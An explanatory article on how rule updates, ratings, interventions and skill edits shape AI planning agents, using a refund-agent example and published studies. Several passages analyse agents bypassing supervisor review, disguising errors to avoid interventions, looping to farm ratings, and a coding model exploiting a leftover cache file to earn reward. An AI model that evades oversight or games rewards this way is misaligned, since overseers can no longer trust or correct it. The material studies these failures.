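# Feeding rule changes and supervisor feedback into an AI planner: benefits and risks

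## How rules and feedback reach a planning agent

An AI planner chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Examples include route finders and language-model agents, which are large language models connected to tools that let them look up records, send messages or move money. A learned heuristic is anything the planner has learned that influences which actions it tries first. Organisations that run agents influence these heuristics by changing the rules the agent must follow and by judging its work through ratings, corrections and overrides. Rule changes and feedback can keep an agent in line with current rules and stop it repeating mistakes. They can also leave old heuristics unchanged, or teach the agent to avoid whatever its supervisors flag while the harm that prompted the flag continues.

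A shop might, for example, use an AI customer-service agent to handle complaints and issue refunds. The agent can look up an order, check a customer's identity, pay a refund or pass the case to a human manager. The shop's written policy allows refunds up to 60 days after purchase, but one Monday the company cuts the limit to 30. Supervisors read some of the finished tickets and score each from 1 to 5. The agent's oversight system consists of these supervisors and the software that flags suspicious refunds and delivers the new rule. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests a support agent in much the same position, with a written policy and a set of tools, on 132 cases. Only an executed tool call counts as a decision, so a refund approved in words alone doesn't count as approved.

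### From puzzles to language models

The notion of a heuristic comes from search. A Rubik's cube has about 43 billion billion positions, far too many for a program to examine on the way to a solution, so it needs some estimate of which ones deserve attention. The standard algorithm, A\* (pronounced "A star"), gives each position n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of getting from the start to n, and h(n) is the heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost. A\* always continues from the position with the lowest score. If h is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost, A\* returns a route with the lowest possible cost.

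When h overestimates the remaining cost of the best route, A\* can return a worse one. Suppose one partial route has cost 4 so far and has 3 to go, which h estimates correctly, for a score of 7. Another has cost 2 and has 4 to go, but h estimates 6, for a score of 8. A\* finishes the first route at a total cost of 7 and never continues the second, which would have cost 6. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, prove that the extra cost cannot exceed the largest overestimate along the best route, so long as A\* may revisit positions. In this example, the overestimate was 2 and the extra cost was 1. A planner that passes over a good option because its estimate was too pessimistic also gathers no evidence that the option was good.

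People used to design h by hand, but programs now often learn it. Agostinelli (2026), in *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions*, describes how a neural network can learn h by correcting its estimates against one another. At the goal, the training target is zero. Anywhere else, the target is the smallest sum, over all possible steps, of the step's cost and the network's current estimate for the position it leads to. Over many rounds, accurate values spread backwards from the goal. Futuhi and Sturtevant note that learned heuristics typically lose admissibility, and *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) gives the example of DeepCubeA, which solves the cube with an inadmissible heuristic.

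This kind of training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Nobody tells it which action was right. It tries things, and training makes the actions that led to more reward likelier next time. What matters is the total over time, so a well-trained agent will accept a poor reward now for better ones later. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, has the example of a drone that relays phone signals and leaves a busy area to recharge: it earns less at once but does not run flat in mid-mission. To make such choices the agent learns value estimates, which are predictions of the total reward it can expect from a given situation or action. (Textbooks call the agent's way of choosing actions its "policy". Below, that word means only an organisation's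 written policy.)

Value estimates serve the same purpose as the heuristic h, but with the opposite sign. If the reward for each step is minus its cost, and later rewards count as much as early ones, then the best achievable value of a position equals minus the lowest remaining cost.

A language-model agent may not have a single function that serves as its heuristic. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using reinforcement learning in planning. In the first, designers leave the language model unchanged to propose actions and train a separate value function to score them during a search, which is close to A\* with a learned h. In the second, they train the language model itself to produce better plans directly. The heuristic is then in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and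 makes some next steps likelier than others, such as "check the order date" over "pay the refund".

Much of what steers an agent is in the text it reads, not in its weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that processes returns. The agent keeps records of individual requests and may distil a general rule from hundreds of them, for instance that customers whose goods arrived damaged within seven days qualify for express replacement. It may also hold scripts for carrying out a return. A written procedure like this, which the agent reads and follows, is called a skill. All of this material serves the same function as h, and errors in it can be expensive because a refund agent can't back out of a refund it has already paid, as a search program can back out of a poor route.

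### Rules and ratings

The Monday change is a rule update, in which people with authority over the agent alter what it may, must or must not do. It applies to every future ticket, including kinds the agent has never seen, and takes effect before anyone has broken it. A supervisor's 2 out of 5 is evaluative feedback, a judgement of one thing that has already happened. The score doesn't define what is allowed, and the agent has to infer the reason for it. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists evaluative feedback, advice about which action to take, and an expert's power to disallow actions as separate categories.

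In practice, rules and feedback get mixed, because supervisors grade against the rules. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) includes instructions for a quality inspector who gives each response one score from 1 to 5, covering both the choice of tools and compliance with the service policy, so a low score could mean a forbidden refund or a mistyped order number. An agent can also get a good result while breaking a rule. *Beyond IVR* (2026) describes support agents that reach the customer's goal by going straight to approval, which violates the business's procedure. *CXBench* (2026), a set of 120 customer-service tasks in fields from banking to government benefits, scores the outcome and the process separately, because an agent can leave the database in the correct final state after processing a return that the customer never confirmed.

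If a company enforces the 30-day limit only through ratings, by marking down every late refund and letting the agent learn, the limit becomes a penalty that the agent can weigh against other rewards. Suppose a satisfied customer is worth 1 point of reward, a refusal is worth nothing, and a late refund loses 5 points when a supervisor catches it. If supervisors read one ticket in ten, the expected penalty is half a point, so the late refund still scores higher than a refusal. A penalty of 20 would average 2 points and make refusal the better choice, except when a customer's satisfaction was worth more than 2. A prohibition would rule out the late refund regardless of the reward. Bista illustrates the weakness of penalties with one of −100 for a collision, noting that the agent may still choose to crash if it expects enough reward elsewhere, if the designers scaled the penalty wrongly, or if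 its value estimates are inaccurate in unfamiliar situations.

Engineers have a more careful method, which records violations as a separate cost and asks for the most reward within a budget for that cost. But the usual way of training for it brings the trade-off back, because the agent ends up maximising

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where J_R is the expected reward, J_C the expected cost and d the budget. Training raises the multiplier λ while the cost is over budget and lets it fall when the cost is under. Bista describes λ as a learned price of violation, and a worked example in the book shows the price deciding the outcome. A drone can fly to a crowded spot, which improves reward by 5.2 and adds 1.4 to the safety cost, or hover, which improves reward by 2.8 and adds 0.2. At a price of 4 the flight scores −0.4 and hovering scores 2.0. At any price below 2, the flight wins. A separate hard check in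 the same example rejects the flight, and it would do so at every price. The budget is also a limit on an average, so it can permit some violations, and more may occur while λ is still adjusting.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) uses penalties because constrained methods handle only certain kinds of limit and earlier researchers got good results from penalties. It also observes that constrained training usually turns into something resembling a penalty anyway. This argument seems fair where a few violations are tolerable, as with a refund that is slightly too generous, but it is a poor one where even a single violation is unacceptable.

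Anthropic draws a similar line in its January 2026 constitution for the Claude models, which mostly sets out factors for the model to weigh and keeps "hard constraints" for things it should never do. Anthropic explains that fixed rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. The 30-day limit has the same weakness, for example when a customer's parcel arrives on day 31.

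### Four places a message can land

Suppose a company decides to stop giving refunds more than 30 days after purchase. The quickest way to get this rule to the agent is through the context, the text that the model receives each time it produces a step. Someone adds the rule to the agent's instructions, and it applies from the next conversation. Anyone can read it there, and deleting it reverses the change. The agent can also apply the rule to cases it has never handled, such as partial refunds or gift cards, to the extent that the model understands the wording. But the rule works only while it is in the context, where other text also influences the model and may conflict with it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described one way to resolve such conflicts, in which every instruction has an authority level and the model should give priority to the higher one.

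An agent can fail a task even when it has the relevant rules in view. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites published results on the banking part of τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. The best models completed only about 40% of the tasks, even when their instructions included the documents needed for each one. This completion rate reflects failures of every kind, including broken rules.

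Feedback can also change what the agent has stored. Tablan and colleagues built a system that does this for models whose weights stay fixed. After each conversation, the agent learns whether it succeeded, and in one version of the experiment it also receives the correct sequence of actions after a failure. It then writes a rule of the form "WHEN this situation arises, THEN take that action", which it can search for later. The researchers ran 97 banking tasks four times each. Mistral Large's success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it also received corrections. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. The researchers work for the company behind the memory system, and the later attempts repeated the same tasks, so the result is better evidence that agents retain a lesson than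 that they can apply it to new tasks.

Stored notes change an agent's behavior almost as quickly as instructions do. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), agents that saved feedback to files needed only two rounds of feedback to match or beat agents that critiqued and rewrote every draft. People can also read and edit the notes, which is a large part of why *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) argues for keeping at least some procedures in explicit form. But undoing a lesson takes more work than deleting a line of instructions, because an editor has to find every note and skill that assumes 60 days.

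How far a note generalises depends on when the agent retrieves it. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) points out that a skill available to every task also reaches kinds of task that appeared only after it was tested. For example, a lesson about refunds may affect how the agent handles warranty claims. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes letting an agent write to its own procedures as significantly riskier than letting it write to its records or store of facts, because a bad procedure can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions. Some developers therefore test a revised skill before letting the agent use it.

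Training the limit into the weights is slow, because the company needs examples or ratings and then a training run. Tablan and colleagues add that every update needs a new round of evaluation and safety checks, and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases older abilities. Some training algorithms also limit how far a single update can shift the model's behaviour, including PPO, which Zhang and colleagues call the dominant algorithm for aligning language models. After training, nobody can read the 30-day limit in the weights. The company can undo the training by restoring an earlier copy of the model, but it then loses everything else the model has learned since. The benefit is that the agent needs no reminder of the limit in its context and can apply the lesson to cases outside the training data. It may also apply the lesson too broadly. An agent penalised for late refunds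 might become less willing to grant any refund. According to Retzlaff and colleagues, developers decide at deployment whether to let the agent keep learning, freeze it, or retrain it when its environment changes.

Finally, the company can leave the agent as it is and change the refund tool so that it rejects any order more than 30 days old. A check like this, outside the agent, is an enforcement layer; Bista calls it a shield. It works as soon as engineers switch it on, whatever the agent has learned, and they can read it as ordinary code and switch it off. However, it does not generalise at all. A few lines of code can easily compare two dates but cannot readily judge whether the agent explained the customer's rights or made a promise it could not keep. *CXBench* gives both as examples of what an agent may have to get right. The agent may also still promise the late refund, leaving the customer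 waiting for money that the tool will not pay.

Blocking an action doesn't necessarily teach the agent to stop proposing it. Bista warns that if engineers train an agent normally and add the filter only at deployment, the agent may never learn the limit and may keep proposing refunds on day 45 that the tool rejects. Filtering during training makes exploration safer, though the agent may come to depend on the filter. Engineers can also use the blocked proposals as a training signal, so that the agent learns to propose permitted actions. In either case, Bista holds that engineers must update the value estimates using the action that took place. Suppose the agent proposes a late refund, the filter sends the case to a manager instead, and the customer leaves content. The training data should credit the referral, because crediting the refund would strengthen the habit that the company banned on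 Monday.

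## What a supervisor's rating tells the agent to change

When a supervisor rates a refund ticket 4 out of 5, the learning algorithm receives one number and has to turn it into a change in behaviour. It can treat the number as a reward to maximise over time, as a label meaning that the action was right, or as a judgement that the action was better than what the agent usually does. These interpretations teach much the same lesson for a single choice between actions, but they can train very different behaviour over several steps. Some newer systems also learn from written feedback from the supervisor or user, which can include what the agent should have done instead.

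### Adding up the ratings

Standard reinforcement learning adds ratings up like any other reward. Suppose an agent stands three steps from a goal that ends the task, and its supervisor gives +1 for every step closer. The discount is 0.9, so each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as it would have one step earlier. Walking to the goal earns

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

The agent could instead step forward, step back, and repeat this forever. If steps back earn nothing, shuttling earns

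1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26

The supervisor meant "keep going", but the agent earns more reward from these ratings by never reaching the goal. If each step back subtracts 1, moving back and forth earns only 1/1.9 = 0.53, and the agent walks to the goal. A smaller penalty may not be enough. The incentive to turn back is strongest one step from the goal, where finishing earns 1 and going back once before finishing earns 1.71 minus the penalty. The penalty must therefore exceed 0.71 to make finishing the better choice.

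People readily give ratings like these. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked online participants to train cartoon dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. The participants rated 24 separate moves on a scale from an electric shock to a few treats. Of 39 people, 36 gave ratings that would reward a dog for going round in circles. For loops that mixed scolding and praise, the researchers relied on the participants' opinions of whether a dog would find the combination worthwhile.

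In a later experiment, 180 people trained learning programs, shown on screen as dogs, to follow a path into a house. People could teach the whole task to programs that treated feedback as a sign of which action was correct. Programs that maximised total reward learned to stay on the path, but people could not reliably get them into the house. Among these, programs that planned ahead did worse than those that learned by trial and error, presumably because they were better at finding loops that kept earning reward. The trainers did not reduce the rewards that the programs were exploiting.

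Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment mainly to communicate. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) similarly found that people who are punished consider what the punishment is meant to tell them as well as how unpleasant it is. The dog trainers were paid online participants with a simple task, and a quality inspector with a scoring guide may be more careful. The same problem could still arise in a shop, where an agent that earns a point each time it confirms a customer's details can earn more points by confirming them again.

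One remedy is to discount future ratings more heavily. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, traced these loops to people's tendency to give positive ratings and found that heavy discounting was necessary in tasks that end at a goal. In the example above, the agent no longer gains by looping once the discount factor falls below about 0.62, even if steps back carry no penalty. But at a discount factor of 0.6, a reward ten steps away keeps only 0.6% of its value, so the agent can hardly plan for it.

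Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a different remedy in 1999, for tasks that already have a reward of their own. Designers often add a bonus to such a reward to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. The bonus is safe if it has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the agent's situation before the step, s′ is the situation after it, and γ is the discount. Φ, the potential, is any fixed score for how promising a situation is, with a value of zero once the task has ended. The theorem states that adding F never changes which behaviour is best, and that any bonus of another form will change it in at least some tasks.

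When the agent adds up its discounted bonuses, the potential it gains on arriving at each state cancels the potential it loses on leaving, so the total is −Φ(start) whatever route it takes. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the first step forward in the example earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, and the step back earns 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7. Walking to the goal then earns 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3 in discounted bonuses, and shuttling forever also earns (1.2 − 0.63)/(1 − 0.81) = 3. Because the loop earns no more than walking to the goal, even a small reward for reaching the goal is enough to make the agent finish.

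Supervisors' ratings rarely have this form. A supervisor would have to rate every step and penalize each step back by exactly the right amount. The theorem also guarantees only that potential-based ratings won't change which behavior is best under an existing reward. If there is no other reward, these ratings give every route the same total, so the agent has no reason to prefer one.

### Treating a rating as a label

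In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) avoided the loops by not adding up the ratings. Their method, TAMER, trains a model to predict what rating a person would give each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. After each rating, the algorithm corrects the prediction by a fraction of its error. If the trainer gives no rating, the algorithm leaves the prediction unchanged, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. In the shuttling example, a TAMER agent predicts +1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, so it walks to the goal.

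Training with ratings works if the trainer has already considered the long-term consequences of the agent's actions, since the agent doesn't. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer can do this. Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents were clearing an average of about 66 lines a game. A competing method needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines a game. But the best program that learned without a trainer cleared more than 586,000 lines a game after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. The ratings helped the agents improve quickly at first, but the trainers' knowledge of the game limited how well the agents could learn to play.

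Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treated feedback more explicitly as evidence about which action is right. The trainer labels an action "right" or "wrong", and each label is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a right choice is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Unreliable labels have little influence. With C at 0.8, two more "right" labels than "wrong" give a probability of 0.94. With C at 0.55, close to a coin toss, they give only 0.60. The algorithm adjusts this probability for the labels on the alternatives, then multiplies the result by the agent's own estimate, from experience, of the probability that the action is best.

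The researchers tested this with a simulated trainer on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method so that zero meant no improvement on an agent without feedback. When the trainer labelled every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, against 0.54 and 0.11 for converting the same labels into reward. When the trainer labelled half the actions and got 80% of those right, policy shaping still scored higher on Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but lower on Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17). The algorithm also had an estimate of C from the start, whereas a company would have to work out how reliable its supervisors are.

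A NeurIPS reviewer objected that counting labels still turns them into values. It does, but each count applies to one action in one situation, and the agent doesn't add up the counts along its route, so it can't gain anything by going in circles.

### Comparing an action with the agent's usual behaviour

TAMER and policy shaping both work best if the same action deserves the same rating whenever it occurs. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people don't rate this way. Participants trained a virtual dog that behaved badly, passably or well in the first two rounds, depending on their group. In the third round, every group saw the same passable walk. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen the dog behave badly rated the first step of that walk +9.8 on average, while those who had seen it behave passably rated it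 −18.3 and those who had seen it behave well rated it −10.8.

Reinforcement learning has a quantity that behaves like these ratings, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. V(s) is the expected total if it behaves as usual from s onward. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than the agent's normal behaviour.

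Suppose a customer's goods arrive damaged, and refusing help is worth 0, a voucher 5 and a replacement 10. Offering a voucher has an advantage of about +5 when the agent almost always refuses, but about −5 once it has learned to send replacements. The advantage of a replacement starts near +10 and shrinks towards zero as replacements become routine. Trainers often give feedback in a similar way, praising an improvement at first and then gradually stopping.

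The researchers' algorithm, COACH, uses the trainer's rating in place of the advantage. A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and no rating leaves its likelihood unchanged. If the ratings match the true advantage, training converges on behaviour that no small change would improve, though a very different approach might still be better.

A test on a small wheeled robot showed the difference from TAMER. A researcher used many quick rewards to teach a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the researcher rewarded it once more for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so the reward the robot predicted for staying still fell below the reward it predicted for moving. Under COACH,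 any reward for staying still strengthens that behaviour. COACH learned all five behaviours the team tried, each in under two minutes, although the trainer had co-written the paper. A 2021 survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, reports that a similar approach later worked with raw pixels as input.

Old ratings can be misleading if a company stores them and trains the agent on them later. A supervisor who gave vouchers 4 out of 5 in March, when the agent was refusing everyone, may have done so because vouchers were better than refusals. By June, when the agent normally sends replacements, training on that score would push it back towards vouchers. Recording which version of the agent each rating was for would help.

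### When a supervisor steps in

Supervisors also give feedback by intervening, whether they block an action, replace it with another or take over the case. What the agent learns from an intervention depends heavily on its algorithm. Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt studied replacement of the agent's chosen actions in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). They proved that some common algorithms ignore the replacements, while others learn to avoid any that reduce their reward.

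Suppose a shop's agent earns 10 points for paying a refund. On the normal route, a supervisor reviews the case and half the time refers it to a manager, which earns the agent nothing. The agent can also bypass the review, but it loses 1 point for doing so. An algorithm that compares the totals of complete runs, such as evolutionary search, learns the bypass because it earns 9 points, while the normal route averages 5.

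Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action separately, can reach the opposite result. It assumes that the agent will take the best available action at every later step. If the training data record the action that took place, every recorded payment earned 10 points, and the supervisor's referrals count as a different action. Q-learning therefore values the normal route at 10, and the agent has no reason to avoid the review. If engineers instead record the payment that the agent proposed, even when the supervisor replaced it, the value of paying drops to 5 and Q-learning also ranks the bypass higher. Training on the action that took place, as Bista advises, can therefore also remove the incentive to avoid supervision.

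However, an agent that ignores interventions keeps proposing actions that its supervisor stops. This is acceptable if the intervention is a safety measure that should work regardless of the agent's objective, but it wastes information if the supervisor was correcting a mistake.

RLIF (Luo et al., 2024) instead uses the intervention as the training signal. It gives the agent a reward of −1 for the action just before a person takes over, according to Xue, An and Yan's *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*. The supervisor doesn't need to be good at the task, because the agent learns from the decision to step in and doesn't have to copy what the supervisor does next.

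An agent trained like this learns to reduce interventions. If supervisors see every action and step in only for real mistakes, it can do so only by avoiding errors. If it can affect what they notice, it may instead learn to disguise them. Suppose each intervention carries a one-point penalty and supervisors catch an error half the time, but only a tenth of the time if the agent disguises it. Disguising the error then cuts the average penalty from 0.5 to 0.1. With no other reward, avoiding the error is still better, because it brings the penalty to zero. But if the error also earns the agent 0.3 points from satisfied customers, disguising it leaves a net gain of 0.2 and avoiding it leaves nothing, so the agent learns to reduce interventions without reducing the harm they were meant to indicate.

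The agent can also learn to do very little. A refund agent that passes every case to a manager may never need correcting, so supervisors have to step in when it is idle as well as when it is wrong. Supervisors can also be too cautious. In a driving simulator example from Xue and colleagues, a program trained to imitate human interventions was likely to call for help although the car was safe, probably because people had been nervous about nearby hazards. In their own system, a separate program decides when to call a person, who then judges whether the call was necessary. This gives the person more time to think than they would have when deciding whether to take the wheel. The driving agent receives −1 for the action before each call, so how well it is trained depends on how well the calling program has learned.

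### Finding the step that went wrong

A penalty on the last action before an intervention may miss the real mistake, which could have happened much earlier. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on reinforcement learning to pass the penalty back to earlier steps. Working out which action should get the credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem.

When a person rates a fast-moving agent, the main difficulty is the person's reaction time. In one test, Knox and Stone used a simulated car that chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, and they spread each rating over what the car had done between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues let the trainer choose how far back a rating should reach. For their robot, which acted every 33 milliseconds, the influence of a +1 halved with roughly every half-second further back, while the influence of a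 +4 took nearly four minutes to halve. The trainer could therefore use +4 to reward a whole sequence of actions.

These methods work less well for a language-model agent that makes hundreds of tool calls before anyone rates the result. Suppose a certain wrong call lowers the final score by 0.01 on average, while other differences between tasks make scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. Separating the two averages by two standard errors would take about 7,200 runs with the wrong call and 7,200 without it. An algorithm given only final scores can learn to avoid the call, but very slowly.

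Developers can shorten the delay by rating every step, or by using the responses of people and tools. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both, training agents while people use them. After each step, a second model uses what happened next, such as the user's reply or an error message, to rate the step as good, bad or neutral. The researchers call this rating the evaluative signal. If the response also includes advice on how to improve, the second model condenses it into a short hint, which they call the directive signal. For example, "Thanks, looks good" contains only an evaluation, while "You should have checked the file first" also contains advice.

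To learn from a hint, the system adds it to the original prompt and uses the same model to recompute the probability of each word in its earlier response, along with those of the most likely alternatives. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those it gave with the hint. The agent thus learns to behave as though someone had already reminded it. Because the correction works word by word, it can target the part of a response that was wrong, which a single score can't do. However, the model learns little from a hint if it would make the same mistake even after reading it.

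Wang and colleagues tested personal agents entirely with simulated users. A language model played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a simple preference about style, such as feedback at least 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the agent met the user's preference in its first response three times in a row. These were the averages when they trained one shared model on all three users, and when they trained a separate model for each:

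| Method | Shared model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative and directive signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored memory) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored memory) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Using both signals worked better than using either alone. Hints alone were slow, probably because many responses don't contain one. The advantage over stored memory almost disappeared when each user had a separate model instead of a shared one. For the student, Mem0 needed 13.4 sessions, compared with 19.2 for separate training. Poor hints can also cancel the benefit. In a test with a larger model, choosing hints at random took an average of 16.1 sessions, slightly more than the 15.8 needed without hints. The full method avoids this by choosing the hint that agrees best with words to which the model already gave a high probability, and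 by limiting how much any one word's probability can change the model.

The team also tested step-by-step evaluation without simulated users, on agents that used software tools. Using a rating for each step as well as the final result raised the score from 0.19 to 0.25 on competition mathematics problems with tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks in a graphical computer interface. The team measured the second gain on tasks it had also used for training, so it is weak evidence of performance on new tasks.

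The software company Cursor uses a similar method to train its commercial coding model, Composer 2.5, whose runs can extend to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In one example from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely affects the final reward, so during training Cursor inserts a reminder at that point listing the available tools. The reminder makes the wrong call less likely and valid ones more likely, and Cursor then trains the model towards those new probabilities for that turn only. A shop could apply the same kind of correction to only the turn where its agent paid a refund without checking the order date.

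Cursor, which also trains its Composer models on the reactions of live users, applied these hints to problems ranging from coding style to how the model communicates. It hasn't published figures that separate their effect from other improvements in the same version. The hints can correct only behaviour that someone has already identified as a problem. Cursor also kept the reward for the whole task, and the model found unexpected ways to earn it. In one exercise, where it had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program, it found a leftover cache file, worked out the file's format, and recovered part of the deleted code.

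## Storing corrections as written procedures

A company can also correct an agent without retraining it, by using supervisors' notes, overrides and rule changes to edit the agent's written procedures, called skills. But a supervisor who overturns one refused refund decides only that customer's case. Someone still has to work out which other customers the correction covers, and write it into the skill without changing decisions the agent already gets right.

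The best measurements of this approach come from BMO Financial Group. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank maintains an agent that audits the pay slips, tax forms and financial statements in mortgage applications. The agent works from more than 100 skills, which a language model first drafted from 78 policy documents. Each skill links to the policy clauses it is based on.

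### From a reviewer's note to a revised skill

ESCROW collects corrections through three channels. Human reviewers annotate the agent's decisions and override some of them. Software checks records of the agent's runs for mistakes. When the bank amends a policy, a language model compares the new text with the existing skills to find clauses that no skill covers.

A language model then turns each usable correction into a test case with a description of the mistake, a task for the agent to attempt, and a standard for marking the result. In one example, the agent had to report the base pay printed on a pay slip and compare it with the hourly rate times the hours worked. It had filled in the calculated figure for both, so a forged pay slip would always have looked consistent. The new test case requires the printed figure. If a reviewer's note doesn't include enough information to establish the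 right answer, the model is instructed to skip it rather than guess. About 3% of the feedback is general advice that nobody could mark as right or wrong. ESCROW attaches this advice to the relevant skill as background and never tests it.

Next, ESCROW retrieves the skills most relevant to the failures. It splits the cases into batches and gives each batch to a separate diagnoser, a language model that looks for the cause of the failures and proposes changes to particular skills. The diagnosers work in parallel, and ESCROW discards the proposals for any skill that fewer than 40% of them propose changing. Another model merges the remaining proposals into one plan and rewrites the chosen skills, using some previously solved cases as examples of behaviour to preserve. ESCROW reshuffles the batches in every cycle so that related failures eventually reach the same diagnoser.

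The agent then attempts the test cases with the rewritten skills. ESCROW keeps the new version only if it passes a regression gate, a check that an edit hasn't broken too much of what already worked:

PR_c(new) ≥ (1 − ε)PR_c(start)

PR_c is the pass rate in category c, and ε is the tolerance, normally 5%. The bank has three categories: routine cases, hallucinations (answers with no support in the documents) and special cases, which the policy doesn't clearly cover. If the pass rate for hallucinations starts at 0.80, a new version needs at least 0.76 in that category, however much it improves the other two. Each version is always compared with the skills at the start of the run. If it only had to come within 5% of the previous version, ten edits could lower a category to 60% of its original pass rate.

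ESCROW also compares the accuracy and running cost of versions that pass the gate. It drops a version if another is at least as good on both and better on one. It keeps up to three versions for the bank to choose from, and stops after three cycles without improvement.

Finally, the cases that the chosen version solves join a pool of earlier fixes. Later runs test new edits on a sample from this pool. The sample is half as large as the current set of cases, and cases that depend on the edited skills get priority. If an edit breaks a tenth of the cases that rely on a skill, a sample of 20 such cases would include at least one broken case 88% of the time. The gate could still accept the edit, because one failure may not lower the category's pass rate by 5%.

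### Results at the bank

The researchers compared ESCROW with other methods on 210 held-out cases, 70 in each category. All the methods used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. AutoSkill is an earlier system that also revises skills automatically.

| Method | Routine | Hallucination | Special | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies in the prompt, no skills | 0.586 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.210 |
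| Skills drafted by a model | 0.657 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.233 |
| Skills edited by experts | 0.714 | 0.657 | 0.429 | 0.600 |
| AutoSkill | 0.786 | 0.800 | 0.543 | 0.710 |
| ESCROW | 0.857 | 0.914 | 0.629 | 0.800 |

ESCROW and AutoSkill got different results on 37 of the 210 cases. ESCROW did better on 28 of these, a split that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0026). The experts revised their skills by judgement, without systematic retesting, so people with the same testing tools might score higher than they did.

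In these scores, a case counts as passed if the agent gets it right in any of three attempts, so a case that it gets right half the time would pass 88% of the time. This scoring rule doesn't explain ESCROW's lead over AutoSkill, which was larger with a single attempt (0.144) than with three (0.090). Two thirds of the test consists of hallucinations and special cases, so the scores don't show how accurate the agent is on an ordinary day's files.

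The bank's staff tested their own system on private data and on τ-bench, where the gains were much smaller. ESCROW scored 0.96 on 25 held-out airline cases, against 0.92 for AutoSkill, a difference of one case. On 40 retail cases, it tied for the best score at 0.98. An agent with only the written policy in its prompt already scored 0.84 on the airline cases and 0.88 on the retail cases, so corrections had less room to improve the results.

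It isn't clear how much the category gate contributes. In a smaller experiment, with 40 cases to learn from, ESCROW scored 0.762 on the held-out cases with the gate and 0.743 without it, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The gate did reject four of the nine versions in the standard run. Those four had good overall scores but had become worse in one category. The size of the diagnosers' batches had a larger effect. Two of the four alternative sizes reduced the score to 0.595 and 0.552, slightly worse than the experts' skills. Shu and colleagues ran each setting only once, so chance may account for some of these differences, but another company couldn't count on getting 0.800 with its own settings.

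The evidence for the pool of earlier fixes is stronger. The researchers replayed four consecutive 15-day periods of the bank's feedback, with 210 cases from each, and ran ESCROW with and without the pool. After every round, they retested the agent on all the cases collected so far. Without the pool, the pass rate fell from 0.857 after the first round to 0.814, 0.767 and finally 0.700. With the pool, it stayed near 0.84. The final difference was 0.138, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.18.

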